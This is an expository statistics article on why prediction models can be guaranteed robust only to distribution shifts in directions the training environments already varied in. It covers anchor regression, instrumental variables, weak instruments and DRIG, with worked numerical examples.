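# Why robustness cannot be guaranteed for directions of distribution shift absent from training

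## What a shift direction is and what counts as a guarantee

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a predictive model and the data on which it is later used. A model is robust to a shift if its errors stay acceptably small when the shift occurs. Statisticians can sometimes prove robustness, usually with training data from several different sets of conditions, because the differences among those conditions are evidence of how the world can change. Such proofs can cover changes far larger than any in the training data, as long as the inputs shift in directions in which they already shifted there. No such proof exists for a shift in a new direction without an added assumption, because models that fit the training data equally well predict different effects for that shift.

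Predictive models in intensive care tend to lose accuracy when a new hospital adopts them. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger et al., 2025) studies this problem using records of 400,000 patients from nine databases in Europe, the United States and China. The hospitals differ in their measuring equipment, in how readily their clinicians prescribe certain drugs and in which patients they admit. A hospital outside the collection that wants to use a model trained on these records needs to know under which further differences the model is guaranteed to stay accurate, and an average score over the original hospitals doesn't show this.

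### Environments, causes and hidden confounding

Each of those databases is an *environment*, one set of conditions under which someone collected data. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) gives subpopulations, experimental conditions and time periods as other examples. A *shift* is a change in the input distribution from one environment to another.

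Any claim about an unseen environment needs an account of what stays the same there. The usual one is a *structural causal model*, a list of equations that produce each variable from its direct causes and a noise term. An intervention replaces some of these equations and leaves the rest unchanged, and that the rest stay unchanged is a substantive assumption. *Causality and Generalizability* (Jakobsen, 2021) explains that a regression equation such as Y = γX + noise describes only which values occur together. Reading it as a claim that Y would rise by γ if someone raised X by one requires an assumption about the mechanism, and observational data alone cannot refute that assumption. However, using a structural causal model doesn't require believing every causal relationship in it. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) uses the equations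 to generate possible test distributions, and requires only that they get the training and test distributions right.

The main obstacle is *hidden confounding*, an unobserved influence on both the inputs and the outcome. Londschien and colleagues give the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. This effect is physiological and should hold in every hospital. Vasopressor use is also associated with higher mortality because clinicians give the drugs to severely ill patients, and this association can change with treatment policy. The *causal coefficient* of an input is how much the outcome changes when someone intervenes to change the input, whereas the regression coefficient combines that amount with the hidden influence's contribution.

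### The additive shift model

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, put all this into two equations:

X = A + η

Y = β·X + ξ

Here X is the vector of inputs and Y is the outcome. A is the shift, η is the ordinary variation of the inputs around it, and ξ is everything else that affects the outcome. The term β·X multiplies each input by its causal coefficient and adds up the results. Only the distribution of A may differ between environments, while β and the joint distribution of η and ξ stay the same. A is independent of η and ξ, but η and ξ may be correlated, which allows for hidden confounding.

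A is a vector, so it has a direction and a size. The *shift direction* is the combination of inputs that the shift moves. If a new treatment protocol raises only blood pressure, the direction lies along that one input, but if it also lowers lactate, the direction runs diagonally between the two. *Shift strength* is the mean square of the movement along the direction, so a shift of 10 units has strength 100.

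Kostin and colleagues derive the model from a structural causal model in which some inputs may be consequences of the outcome. They do not allow interventions on the outcome or the hidden confounders, so the model excludes a hospital whose patients are sicker in some way that the records miss. It also excludes a miscalibrated sensor, which changes the recorded input without affecting the patient. The framework behind anchor regression (least squares with an extra penalty on the part of the error that varies with the environment) is more permissive. As Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, it also lets shifts enter the equations for the outcome and the hidden variables. The problem with new directions already arises in Kostin and colleagues' narrower model, which is easier to calculate with.

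### A two-input example

Take two inputs, both with causal coefficient 1:

Y = X1 + X2 + ξ

The input noises η1 and η2 are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The outcome noise ξ also has mean zero and variance 1. Its covariance with η1 is 0.5 and its covariance with η2 is zero, so hidden confounding affects only the first input. (A hidden variable of variance 1 that enters both η1 and ξ with weight 0.71 would produce this covariance.) The two training environments are equally common. One shifts X1 by +1, the other by −1, and neither shifts X2. This example is similar to the two-input model in Londschien (2026), *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, but it omits that model's additional, rarer group of environments, which shift the second input by 3 in either direction.

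The analyst sees X1, X2, Y and the environment labels, but not the equations. Least squares on the pooled data gives X1 a coefficient of 1.25 and X2 a coefficient of 1. A separate regression within either environment, with its own intercept, gives X1 a coefficient of 1.5. X1's causal coefficient is 1, but the extra 0.25 or 0.5 improves prediction in training because ξ tends to be high when η1 is high.

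The distribution of the outcome given the inputs differs between these environments, so this is not a *covariate shift*, which changes the inputs but leaves that distribution alone. Suppose the noises are normally distributed and consider cases with X1 = 0 and X2 = 0. In the environment that moved X1 by +1, such a case must have η1 = −1, and its expected ξ is −0.5. In the other environment it must have η1 = +1, and its expected ξ is +0.5. The same inputs therefore go with an average outcome of −0.5 in the first environment and +0.5 in the second, although the equation for Y never changed. A method that only reweights the training cases to match the new inputs wrongly assumes that the relation between inputs and outcome is stable.

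The problem seems to be common, at least in tabular data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) says that missing variables and hidden confounders often change the relation between inputs and outcome in tabular data, whereas in computer vision people label images consistently and most shifts are in the inputs. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of widespread hidden confounding in real tabular benchmarks. It studies a somewhat different case from the additive model, where the relation changes even though the confounder does not. In its case, the distribution of the confounder changes between environments, so the inputs, the outcome and the relation between them can all change at once.

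### Worst-case risk

The *risk* of a predictor under a given distribution is its expected squared error. Its *worst-case risk* is its largest risk over a stated set of possible test distributions, and so depends on which distributions the set includes.

One choice is the set of all mixtures of the training environments. The risk under a mixture is a weighted average of the risks in its components, so the worst mixture is never worse than the worst single environment, and a predictor that does well in every training environment is guaranteed to do well on every mixture. But no mixture of "X1 moved by +1" and "X1 moved by −1" contains an environment in which X1 has moved by 2. Another choice is a ball, meaning all distributions within some distance of the training distribution. Yang and colleagues object that a ball limits the size of a shift without modelling how it arises, so a ball large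 enough to contain the relevant shifts may also contain impossible ones, and a smaller ball may leave out relevant ones.

The additive model offers a third set, namely all shifts in given directions up to a given strength. In the example, let a shift move only X1, with strength at most s, and let a predictor give the two inputs the weights b1 and b2. Its worst-case risk is then

(1 − b1)²(1 + s) + (1 − b2)² + (1 − b1) + 1.

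Only the first term depends on the shift, and it grows with the shift unless b1 equals the causal coefficient. The second is the error from a wrong weight on X2, the third comes from the confounding (twice the covariance of 0.5), and the last is the variance of ξ. For pooled least squares, with weights 1.25 and 1, the formula gives 0.875 at the training strength of 1. At strength 100, with X1 moved by 10, it gives 7.06.

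However, the analyst cannot evaluate this formula from the predictor alone, because worst-case risk also depends on the true model. The 1s from which b1 and b2 are subtracted are the true causal coefficients, and the last two terms depend on the unseen noise.

### Two kinds of guarantee

A robustness guarantee can be one of two kinds. The simpler kind bounds the error itself. For example, if X1 shifts by at most 10, the expected squared error of pooled least squares is at most 7.06. A hospital needs such a bound to decide whether the model is acceptable, but the bound doesn't show whether another predictor would do better. In this case, the best linear predictor for the same set of shifts, which gives X1 a weight of about 1.005, has a worst-case risk just under 1.

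The other kind of guarantee bounds the excess, the gap between a predictor's worst-case risk and the lowest worst-case risk that any predictor could reach if its designer knew the true model. For pooled least squares the gap is about 6.07. Christiansen and colleagues define *distribution generalization* in terms of this gap. Their definition requires that for every tolerance, however small, a single predictor keeps the gap within that tolerance in every model in the class under consideration that produces the same training distribution, so the predictor must be chosen without knowing which of those models is true.

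A predictor can have a small excess and still have a large error. If ξ had variance 100 instead of 1, the best predictor would have an expected squared error of nearly 100. A predictor that matched it would have a perfect guarantee of the second kind but would probably be of no practical use.

Freni and colleagues also use a third quantity, *regret*, which is easily confused with the excess. Regret compares the predictor with the best predictor for each distribution separately, then takes the worst case. The predictor with weight 1.005 on X1 has no excess over the set of shifts up to 10. But in an environment without any shift, its risk is about 0.995, compared with 0.75 for a predictor made for that environment, so its regret there is about 0.245. One argument for regret is that the largest raw error often comes from the noisiest environment, where even the best predictor does badly. Londschien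 makes the same criticism of criteria based on total error, and addresses it by separating the average error in each environment from the scatter around it.

### What unlimited data would settle

Both kinds of guarantee depend on the true model, but the analyst sees only the data it produces. Two models are *observationally equivalent* if they give the same distribution of data in every training environment. For example, suppose that in one model X has variance 1 and Y equals X plus independent noise. In a second model, X equals a hidden variable H, which has the same distribution as X in the first, and Y equals H plus the same noise, so X has no effect on Y. X and Y have the same joint distribution in both models, but if an intervention raises X by one, Y rises by one in the first model and doesn't change in the second. Jakobsen gives a subtler pair of models, which have the same causal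 structure and differ only in their coefficients and noise variances.

A quantity is *identified* if all observationally equivalent models agree on it, so unlimited data from the training environments would determine it. More patients from the same hospitals would reduce sampling error but would not distinguish between two equivalent models. A guarantee does not require every coefficient to be identified. Kostin and colleagues stress that the worst-case risk over a particular set of shifts can be identified even when the model as a whole is not.

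In the two-input example, comparing environments identifies the causal coefficient of X1. Between the environment that shifts X1 by −1 and the one that shifts it by +1, the mean of X1 rises by 2, the mean of X2 does not change, and the mean of Y rises by 2. The noise terms, including the hidden confounding, have the same means in both environments, so the coefficient must be 1. The training data contain no such comparison for X2.

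Suppose one new environment shifts X1 by 10, a hundred times the training strength, and another shifts X2 by 10. For each environment, what can an analyst who has seen only the two training environments guarantee about a predictor's error, or about how much that error exceeds the best predictor's?

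## Finding which directions the training data cover

A robustness guarantee depends first on whether the training environments already differed in the direction of the new shift. Kostin and colleagues give a formula for the covered subspace S, the set of all directions in which the training environments differ. It uses only the inputs and the environment labels, so an analyst can apply it before fitting any model.

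### The calculation

Choose one training environment as the reference. For every other environment e, compute how the means and covariances of the inputs differ from the reference, and combine the differences in one matrix:

D_e = (C_e − C_ref) + (m_e − m_ref)(m_e − m_ref)ᵀ

Here m is the vector of input means and C is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The last term is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the difference in the mean of input i times the difference in the mean of input j. S is the *range* of the sum of the matrices of all the environments, meaning all linear combinations of the sum's columns.

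In the two-input example, the reference is the environment that shifts X1 by −1. The other environment has the same covariances, but its means are higher by (2, 0), so the matrix has a 4 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Its range consists of the multiples of (1, 0), so the training data cover the direction of X1 but not that of X2.

The matrix extends the earlier comparison of means to any number of inputs. With all variables measured from their reference means, the calculation averages the product of each input and the outcome, then subtracts the reference environment's average. Hidden confounding cancels, and the difference equals D_e times the vector of causal coefficients, so it determines that vector only within S. In the example, this gives 4 = 4 × β1 for the first input and 0 = 0 × β2 for the second. The second equation is true for any β2.

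The same subspace limits anchor regression. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019) use a "shift matrix" to describe how the environments affect the variables, and prove that their method protects only against shifts in the span of that matrix's columns. The method's tuning parameter sets how strong those shifts may be but cannot add new directions.

Kostin and colleagues' main analysis assumes that one training environment has no shift. If every environment is shifted, any of them can serve as the reference from which the analyst measures future shifts. They suggest the one whose inputs have the smallest total variance, because differences in covariance can be negative and cancel when added. Suppose X1 has variance 2 in the reference environment, 3 in a second and 1 in a third, with equal means. The differences are +1 and −1, which sum to zero even though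 the variance of X1 changed in both environments. The general version of the formula avoids this by combining the columns of all the separate matrices instead of the columns of their sum. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, rule out such cancellation by assuming a reference environment whose mean squares are no larger than any other environment's in any direction.

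This calculation is necessary even when we know what someone changed in each environment, because an intervention on one input also moves the inputs that depend on it. For example, a drug that acts directly only on blood pressure may shift blood pressure and lactate together.

### Rank and the number of environments

The number of covered directions is the rank of the summed matrix, which can be much smaller than the number of environments. A hundred hospitals that differ only in the mean of X1 cover one direction. More generally, k environments that differ only in their means cover at most k − 1 directions. In one of Kostin and colleagues' simulations, seven environments with 15 inputs cover six directions and leave nine uncovered. The means of the nine intensive-care databases can differ along at most eight directions, however many measurements each database contains.

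Consider four hospitals that record three inputs, with the same covariances everywhere and these means:

| Hospital | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reference) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The summed matrix has the rows (2, −2, 2), (−2, 2, −2) and (2, −2, 8). The second row is the first with its signs reversed, so the rank is 2. Hospital D adds no direction because its shift is the sum of the shifts in B and C. The uncovered direction is (1, 1, 0), in which X1 and X2 rise by the same amount. Predictions under that shift depend on β1 + β2, but comparing the hospitals reveals only β3 and β1 − β2. Checking whether each input moved would miss this gap, because every input moved in two of the hospitals.

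### Changes in spread

A fifth hospital could fill this gap even if its means were the same as hospital A's. Suppose X1 there receives an extra shift that varies from patient to patient, with mean zero and variance 1. The hospital's matrix then has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so (1, 0, 0) becomes a covered direction. Together with the two earlier directions, it brings the rank to 3.

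The two-input example shows why a change in spread is informative. If X2 receives such a shift in a new environment, its variance rises from 1 to 2 and its covariance with Y also rises from 1 to 2. Dividing the second increase by the first gives the causal coefficient, 1. Hidden confounding would have added the same amount to the covariance in both environments, so it would have cancelled in the difference. *Causal Dantzig* (Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2017) turns this calculation into an estimator for any number of inputs. The estimator has a unique solution exactly when the matrix of differences between two environments is invertible, and the two environments then cover every direction. Anchor regression uses only the means, so with two environments it protects against shifts in very few directions, however many inputs the second environment disturbs. Shen and colleagues' method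 also uses the variances, and it protects in all directions if the second environment has larger mean squares in all of them.

Coverage from variances depends more on the additive model than coverage from means does. Suppose the third environment has a noisier device for measuring X2, which adds 1 to the variance of the recorded values. The covariance with Y doesn't change, so the same division gives a causal coefficient of 0 instead of 1. Extra noise that averages zero wouldn't affect a comparison of means. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that measurement error in the inputs doesn't harm their method if its distribution is the same in every environment, but here the error is larger in the third environment.

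A condition present in every training environment doesn't cover any direction, because it cancels when one environment is subtracted from another. If all the training hospitals use a treatment that raises X2 by 5, a new hospital without it has a shift of −5 in an uncovered direction. Ordinary variation among the patients of one hospital doesn't count as coverage either, because it may be confounded.

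How the analyst groups the data also affects what the comparison can reveal. Merging a hospital that raises X2 by 3 with an equally large one that lowers it by 3 produces an environment with no mean shift in X2, although the variance of X2 is higher by 9. Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that averaging over many environments can obscure strong interventions in this way.

### Splitting an anticipated shift

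Once the analyst has S, they can split an anticipated shift into a covered part, its projection onto S, and an uncovered part, the remainder. In the two-input example, a shift of (6, 8) has a covered part of (6, 0), with strength 36, and an uncovered part of (0, 8), with strength 64.

The split is less obvious with the first four hospitals. Suppose a new hospital will raise X1 by 4 and X3 by 3. Projecting (4, 0, 3) gives the covered part (2, −2, 3), with strength 17, and the uncovered part (2, 2, 0), with strength 8. About a third of the shift's strength is uncovered, even though both inputs varied in training. The training data determine how much the covered part changes the mean outcome, 2(β1 − β2) + 3β3, but not how much the uncovered part changes it, 2(β1 + β2).

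The sizes of the covered and uncovered parts depend on the units of the inputs, because changing the units changes which directions are at right angles. If the analyst recorded X2 in units half as large, the same shift would have an uncovered part of (3.2, 0.8, 0) in the original units. So it is sensible to put the inputs on comparable scales first and not to read too much into a figure such as "a third". Whether a shift has any uncovered part doesn't depend on the units.

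Often the analyst cannot specify one particular shift and can only give a matrix that bounds the mean square of the possible shifts in each direction. Kostin and colleagues project that matrix onto S and onto the directions orthogonal to S, which yields the smallest pair of subspaces that together contain all the anticipated shifts. If nothing is known about future shifts, they treat every direction the training data don't cover as possible. Their method minimises a worst-case loss that depends on both subspaces.

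### Estimating the subspace from finite data

With a finite sample, applying the formula literally makes every direction count as covered. Suppose each of the two original environments contributes 5,000 normally distributed observations. The sample variance of X2 will typically differ between them by about 0.03, even though the true variances are equal. The matrix entry for X2 is therefore small but not zero, so the range of the matrix is the whole plane.

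Researchers who work on *stationary subspace analysis* face the same problem from the other side. They look for combinations of variables in a time series whose behaviour stays constant over time, which resemble uncovered directions with periods as the environments. As *Stationary subspace analysis based on second-order statistics* (2021) points out, the estimated eigenvalues for those combinations are never exactly zero. (An eigenvalue here measures how much the environments differ along one of the matrix's principal directions.)

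Kostin and colleagues mention two remedies. The analyst may know the rank in advance, for instance because each of six environments has its own independent mean shift. Otherwise, if a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, the analyst can discard the small ones. With a known rank, the estimated subspace converges to the true one, and the Davis–Kahan theorem limits its tilt to roughly the error in the matrix divided by the gap between the retained and discarded eigenvalues. For the first four hospitals the eigenvalues are 9.46, 2.54 and 0, so an error of 0.05 could tilt the subspace by about one degree. A fully covered shift of 10 might then appear to have an uncovered part of about 0.2.

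Formal tests can replace a cut-off chosen by eye. *Stationary subspace analysis of nonstationary covariance processes* (Sundararajan, Pipiras and Pourahmadi, 2019) derives tests, based on the eigenvalues, for the number of unchanging combinations. *Implementing an Improved Test of Matrix Rank in Stata* (2021) describes software that tests whether the rank of a matrix of regression coefficients exceeds a given number. If the regression predicts the inputs from the environment labels, that rank is the number of directions covered by differences in means.

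The choice of matrix also affects which directions are found. Suppose the true mean of X2 differs by 0.1 between two halves of a sample of 10,000. This adds 0.1², or 0.01, to a matrix that combines differences in means and covariances. The typical error in the difference of variances is 0.03, so a cut-off would probably discard the direction. A direct comparison of means would detect the difference easily, because its standard error is only 0.02. An analyst who is confident that only the means shift should therefore leave the covariances out.

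### Weakly covered directions

A difference of 0.1 in the training data may be detectable but still too small to predict the effect of a shift of 10 accurately. Suppose half of the observations in each original environment have X2 moved by 0.1. Economists call the environment label an *instrumental variable* because it is related to the inputs, is unrelated to the hidden confounders and affects the outcome only through the inputs. After allowing for X1, the instrumental-variable estimate of β2 is the difference in mean outcome between the two halves divided by the difference in mean X2. The outcome noise has variance 1 and contributes a standard error of 0.02 to the numerator. Dividing by 0.1 gives the coefficient a standard error of 0.2. For a test shift of 10, the uncertainty in the prediction is therefore about 2, twice the standard deviation of the outcome noise. The same calculation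 for a shift of 10 in X1, which differs by 2 between its environments, gives 0.1.

If X2 moves by only 0.01, the sampling error of 0.02 gives the estimated difference in X2 the wrong sign about 31% of the time, and sometimes puts it so close to zero that the ratio becomes enormous. Londschien (2025), in *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression*, explains that the estimate then behaves like a ratio of two normal variables, with very heavy tails. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2, but it relies on a normal approximation that no longer holds.

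Economists call this the problem of *weak instruments*. Their standard diagnostic is the first-stage F-statistic, which measures how strongly the instruments predict an input. With one instrument and one input, its expected value is 1 plus the square of the ratio of the true difference to its standard error. The table applies this formula to the example, treating each input separately.

| Difference in mean | Expected F | Standard error of coefficient | Uncertainty after a shift of 10 |
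|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (X1) | about 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.06 | 10 | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 1.25 | formula fails | no reliable figure |
| 0 | 1 | not identified | unlimited |

A common rule treats an instrument as strong enough if F exceeds 10. Londschien traces it to a result by the econometricians Staiger and Stock for one instrument and one input. At that level, a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true coefficient at least 85% of the time, and the bias is at most a tenth of that of ordinary least squares. When a direction passes the rule, the reported uncertainty is roughly right, but it can still be large, such as 3.3 in the prediction.

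The rule can also mislead when there are several inputs. In the hospital example, X1 and X2 could each have a very large F-statistic even if their sum never moved. *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (2020) describes the usual alternative, a matrix that compares the movement caused by the instruments with the ordinary noise in the inputs. The matrix's smallest eigenvalue measures the strength of the weakest direction.

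Londschien's guide uses the economist David Card's data on education and wages for 3,010 men. There are three inputs (education, work experience and its square) and five instruments based on age and on living near a college. A rank test rejects the hypothesis that the instruments move the inputs in only two directions, with a p-value of 0.0014. This is evidence that the inputs moved in all three directions, but it doesn't show that they moved enough for a precise estimate. The test statistic is 15.6, below the 19.45 that one standard criterion requires for reliable confidence intervals with just two inputs. Two instrumental-variable estimators put the effect of a year of education on log wages at 0.145 and 0.172, while ordinary least squares puts it at 0.073.

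Londschien recommends methods that remain valid whether the instruments are weak or strong, instead of first checking F and then using the ordinary interval. One is the Anderson–Rubin test. For each candidate value of β2, it subtracts the implied effect of X2 from the outcome and tests whether the remainder differs between environments. The confidence set contains every candidate for which the test finds no significant difference. If the observed difference in X2 is within about two standard errors of zero, the set has no upper or lower limit, which is correct because the data contain so little information about β2. A narrow set can be misleading when there are more instruments than inputs, because a moderate violation of the model's assumptions can shrink the set and a larger one can empty it.

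Inference about other directions can still be reliable when one direction is weak. Londschien (2025), in *The exact distribution of the conditional likelihood-ratio test in instrumental variables regression*, derives a test that accounts for the strength of every direction, not just the weakest, which makes it substantially more powerful when the strengths differ.

For a robustness guarantee, the cut-off between covered and uncovered should therefore depend on the size of the anticipated shift as well as on statistical significance. A move of 0.1 may be adequate for a test shift of 1, where it leaves an uncertainty of 0.2, but inadequate for a shift of 10. Treating a covered direction as uncovered makes the predictor more cautious than necessary, while the reverse mistake produces a guarantee that may be false. More data from the same environments helps when a direction is weakly covered,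 but not when it is uncovered. With a move of 0.01, a million observations would reduce the standard error of the coefficient to 0.2.

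## Predicting under stronger shifts in covered directions

If a future shift lies entirely in S, the training data are enough to choose the best linear predictor for it and calculate that predictor's worst-case error, even when the shift is much stronger than any in training. The standard method is anchor regression. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove its guarantee in a few lines of algebra, and the proof also shows why the guarantee doesn't cover shifts with a component outside S.

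### The anchor regression objective

Measure the inputs and the outcome from their overall training means, and let a linear predictor have weights b. Its error for a single case is Y − b·X. In each environment these errors have an average, and the individual cases scatter around it. Anchor regression chooses the weights that minimise

mean square of the scatter + γ × mean square of the environments' average errors,

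where each environment counts in proportion to its number of cases. The first term is small if the predictor tracks the differences among patients within a hospital. The second is small if the predictor isn't systematically too high in some hospitals and too low in others. With γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so a larger γ penalises systematic differences between environments more heavily than least squares does.

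The "anchor" is the observed variable that distinguishes the conditions, here the environment label. It can also be a numeric variable that influences the system from outside, such as the date. The second term is then the part of the error that a linear regression on the anchor explains.

Fitting the method takes only ordinary least squares. The analyst multiplies each environment's means of X and Y by √γ, leaves the deviations from those means unchanged, and runs the regression on the result. With γ = 9 in the two-input example, the environment means of X1 and Y both go from ±1 to ±3. The analyst is in effect fitting artificial data in which the environments differ three times as much as they did. This assumes that a shift three times as large moves the outcome three times as far, as it does in a linear model. The means of X2 are zero in both environments, so they stay at zero.

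### Why the minimiser has the lowest worst-case risk

The proof is easiest to follow in the additive model, where X = A + η and Y = β·X + ξ. Write d = β − b for the gap between the causal coefficients and the predictor's weights. Substituting the two equations into the error gives

Y − b·X = d·A + (d·η + ξ).

Suppose that each training environment shifts all its cases by the same amount. Then d·A is that environment's average error, because the noise terms have mean zero, and the bracket is the scatter. The anchor objective is therefore

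E[(d·η + ξ)²] + γ E[(d·A)²].

Now replace A by a new shift v that is independent of the noise. The noise keeps its distribution, so the predictor's risk in the new environment is

E[(d·η + ξ)²] + E[(d·v)²].

The cross term is zero, again because the noise has mean zero and is independent of v. The new shift therefore affects the risk only through the second term.

The next step limits how strong v can be. Let the set of possible shifts contain every v whose mean square along every direction u is at most γ times that of the training shifts:

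E[(u·v)²] ≤ γ E[(u·A)²] for every u.

This holds for every direction, including u = d, so the risk in the new environment is at most the anchor objective. Multiplying the training shifts by √γ gives a shift that reaches this bound, and Londschien gives a single constant shift that also reaches it. The anchor objective therefore equals the worst-case risk over the set for every choice of weights, so the same weights minimise both.

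The inequality confines the guarantee to S. If u is an uncovered direction, u·A is zero in every training environment, so the right-hand side is γ × 0 and the set contains no shift with any component along u, however large γ is. Adding such shifts to the set would break the proof, because the risk would then depend on d·u. The environments' average errors contain no information about d·u, since they involve d only through its product with shifts that occurred.

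The theorem also assumes that the shift is independent of the noise, which can fail. Suppose a new hospital raises X1 only in patients who are severely ill in some unrecorded way. The shift is then correlated with ξ, so the cross term is no longer zero and the theorem doesn't apply, even though X1 is a covered direction.

The earlier formula for worst-case risk required the true causal coefficients, but the theorem needs only two quantities that can be computed from the training data, so it can be used to judge a model that somebody else has fitted. Pooled least squares has average errors of −0.25 and +0.25 in the two environments, so their mean square is 0.0625, and its scatter has a mean square of 0.8125. For shifts of X1 with strength up to 99, the worst-case risk is 0.8125 + 99 × 0.0625 = 7.0. The same calculation works for any linear predictor, so it gives the simpler kind of guarantee,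 a bound on the error itself. For the predictor that minimises the objective, the theorem also gives the other kind, that with unlimited data no other linear predictor has a lower worst-case risk over the same set.

### The example at three shift strengths

In the two-input example the anchor objective is

(1 − b1)²(1 + γ) + (1 − b2)² + (1 − b1) + 1.

This is the earlier formula for worst-case risk with γ in place of the shift strength s, because the training shifts of X1 have a mean square of 1. Minimising it gives X2 a weight of 1 and X1 a weight of 1 + 0.5/(1 + γ). The confounding adds 0.5 to the weight on X1 when γ is zero, and less as γ grows.

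The table compares four choices. The last column gives the lowest risk that any linear predictor can guarantee at the strength in that row.

| Mean-square shift in X1 | Least squares (weight 1.25) | Anchor regression, γ = 9 (weight 1.05) | Causal predictor (weight 1) | Best predictor for that strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.955 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 9 | 1.375 | 0.975 | 1 | 0.975 |
| 99 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.9975 |

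The best achievable risk is 1 − 1/(4(1 + γ)), which rises toward 1 as the possible shift grows. Without any shift, X1 tends to be high when ξ is high, and using this correlation lowers the risk to 0.75. As the possible shift grows, more of the variation in X1 may come from the shift, which is unrelated to ξ. A good predictor therefore relies less on the correlation, and in the limit it loses the whole benefit of 0.25. The best achievable risk never exceeds 1, because a predictor with the causal weight has the error ξ however X1 shifts.

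Least squares fails badly at strength 99 because the shift multiplies the error in its weight, even though that error is only 0.25. The causal predictor never fails in this way, but at strength 1 its risk is 0.125 higher than the best predictor's. Anchor regression lies between them and still works well when the strength of the future shift is misjudged by a fair amount. In this example, a predictor tuned to γ has a lower risk than the causal predictor at all strengths up to 2γ + 1, which is 19 for γ = 9.

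The analyst still has to choose γ. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give one rule for when future environments are drawn from the same population as the training environments and the shifts between them are normally distributed. Setting γ to the 95th percentile of a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, about 3.84, then minimises the 95th percentile of the risk across environments. If the future may be more extreme than that population, the analyst has to choose γ using knowledge of the field, as Shen and colleagues say of their own method. In the example, choosing γ far too large adds at most 0.25 to the risk, while choosing it too small can add any amount.

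Small environments limit how much protection the penalty can give. In a hospital with n patients, even a perfect predictor's average error isn't exactly zero, and its expected square is the noise variance divided by n. The penalty multiplies this sampling error along with the real differences. Londschien shows that with equally large environments, the effective value of γ can't exceed n. With 20 patients per hospital, a nominal γ of 99 is effectively about 17, so quoting only the nominal value overstates how strong a shift the model can withstand.

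### From least squares to instrumental variables

Several familiar methods are special cases of the same objective. At γ = 0 the average errors don't matter, which is equivalent to giving every environment its own intercept. The weight on X1 is then 1.5, the best choice if nothing shifts. At γ = 1 the method is ordinary least squares, which is therefore guaranteed to be the best linear predictor for shifts up to the strength seen in training. As γ grows without limit, the average errors must become equal in all environments if any weights can achieve this. That requirement defines instrumental-variable regression, with the environment labels as instruments.

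In the example, equal average errors require b1 = 1 but place no condition on b2. Among the weights that meet this requirement, anchor regression chooses those with the smallest training error, which sets b2 to its best predictive value. Here that value is the causal coefficient of X2. If X2 were confounded, the two would differ, and the analyst couldn't tell. The guarantee for shifts in X1 would still hold, because no shift in the set multiplies the mistake in b2. This is one reason robust prediction needs weaker conditions than causal inference.

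Another reason is that in the wider model of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the environment may act on the outcome or on hidden variables, which makes it an invalid instrument. Suppose the two training environments act on the hidden variable that enters both η1 and ξ, instead of directly on X1, and change X1 and ξ together by ±1. Y then moves by 2 whenever X1 moves by 1, although the causal coefficient of X1 is still 1. The anchor weight is now 2 − 0.5/(1 + γ), which tends to 2 as γ grows. With a weight of 2 on X1, the predictor has a risk of 1 however far the hidden variable moves. The causal predictor's risk is 1 plus the strength of the shift, so it reaches 100 at strength 99. In a simulation by Rothenhäusler and colleagues in which the shift acted on a hidden confounder, the causal predictor had a higher error than least squares at every shift size.

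The same example shows that coverage can depend on more than the inputs. Suppose an analyst trains on environments that move the hidden variable, obtains a weight of 2, and then uses the model where someone moves X1 directly by 10. The inputs shift in the same direction as they did in training, yet the risk is 101. This can't happen in the narrower model of Kostin and colleagues, where shifts act only on the inputs and S alone determines which shifts are covered. In the wider model, a direction describes how the shift enters the inputs, the outcome and the hidden variables together. A future shift is covered only if it matches the training shifts in all three, and an analyst with only input data can check only the match in the inputs.

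The wider model also doesn't guarantee that the lowest achievable worst-case risk levels off as γ grows. Suppose one environment raises X1 by 1, and with it Y, while another raises Y alone by 1. No weights can give both environments the same average error as an unshifted one. The theorem still holds for every γ, but every predictor's worst-case risk now grows in proportion to γ. Rothenhäusler and colleagues rule this out by requiring two covariance matrices to have equal rank, a condition analysts can test on the training data. They also report that if this condition holds and the weights at γ = 0 match those in the limit of large γ, then the weights are the same for every γ and the predictor's risk is constant under shifts of any strength in covered directions.

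### Adding changes in spread

Because anchor regression uses only differences in means, no value of γ makes it protect against more random, mean-zero variation in X2 than the training data contained. The method of Shen and colleagues, distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), compares whole squared errors instead. With one environment as the reference, its objective is

risk in the reference environment + γ × weighted average of (risk in each environment − risk in the reference environment).

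At γ = 0 the objective is least squares on the reference environment alone, and at γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data. If the environments differ only in their means and the reference has no shift, the objective is the same as in anchor regression.

In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a single input has a causal coefficient of 2, noise variances of 1 and a noise covariance of 0.5. There are two equally weighted environments. The reference environment has no shift, and in the other the input receives a random shift with mean 0.5 and variance 1, which gives a mean square of 1.25. Pooled least squares gives the input a weight of 2.31 and is the best predictor for mean-square shifts up to 0.625, the average over the two environments. Anchor regression with γ = 5 multiplies only the part of this average that comes from the shift's mean, so it gives a weight of 2.24 and protects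 against mean-square shifts up to 1.125. DRIG with γ = 5 multiplies the whole average, so it gives a weight of 2.12 and protects up to 3.125. Anchor regression would need γ = 21 to match this, and if the shift's mean were zero, no γ would be large enough.

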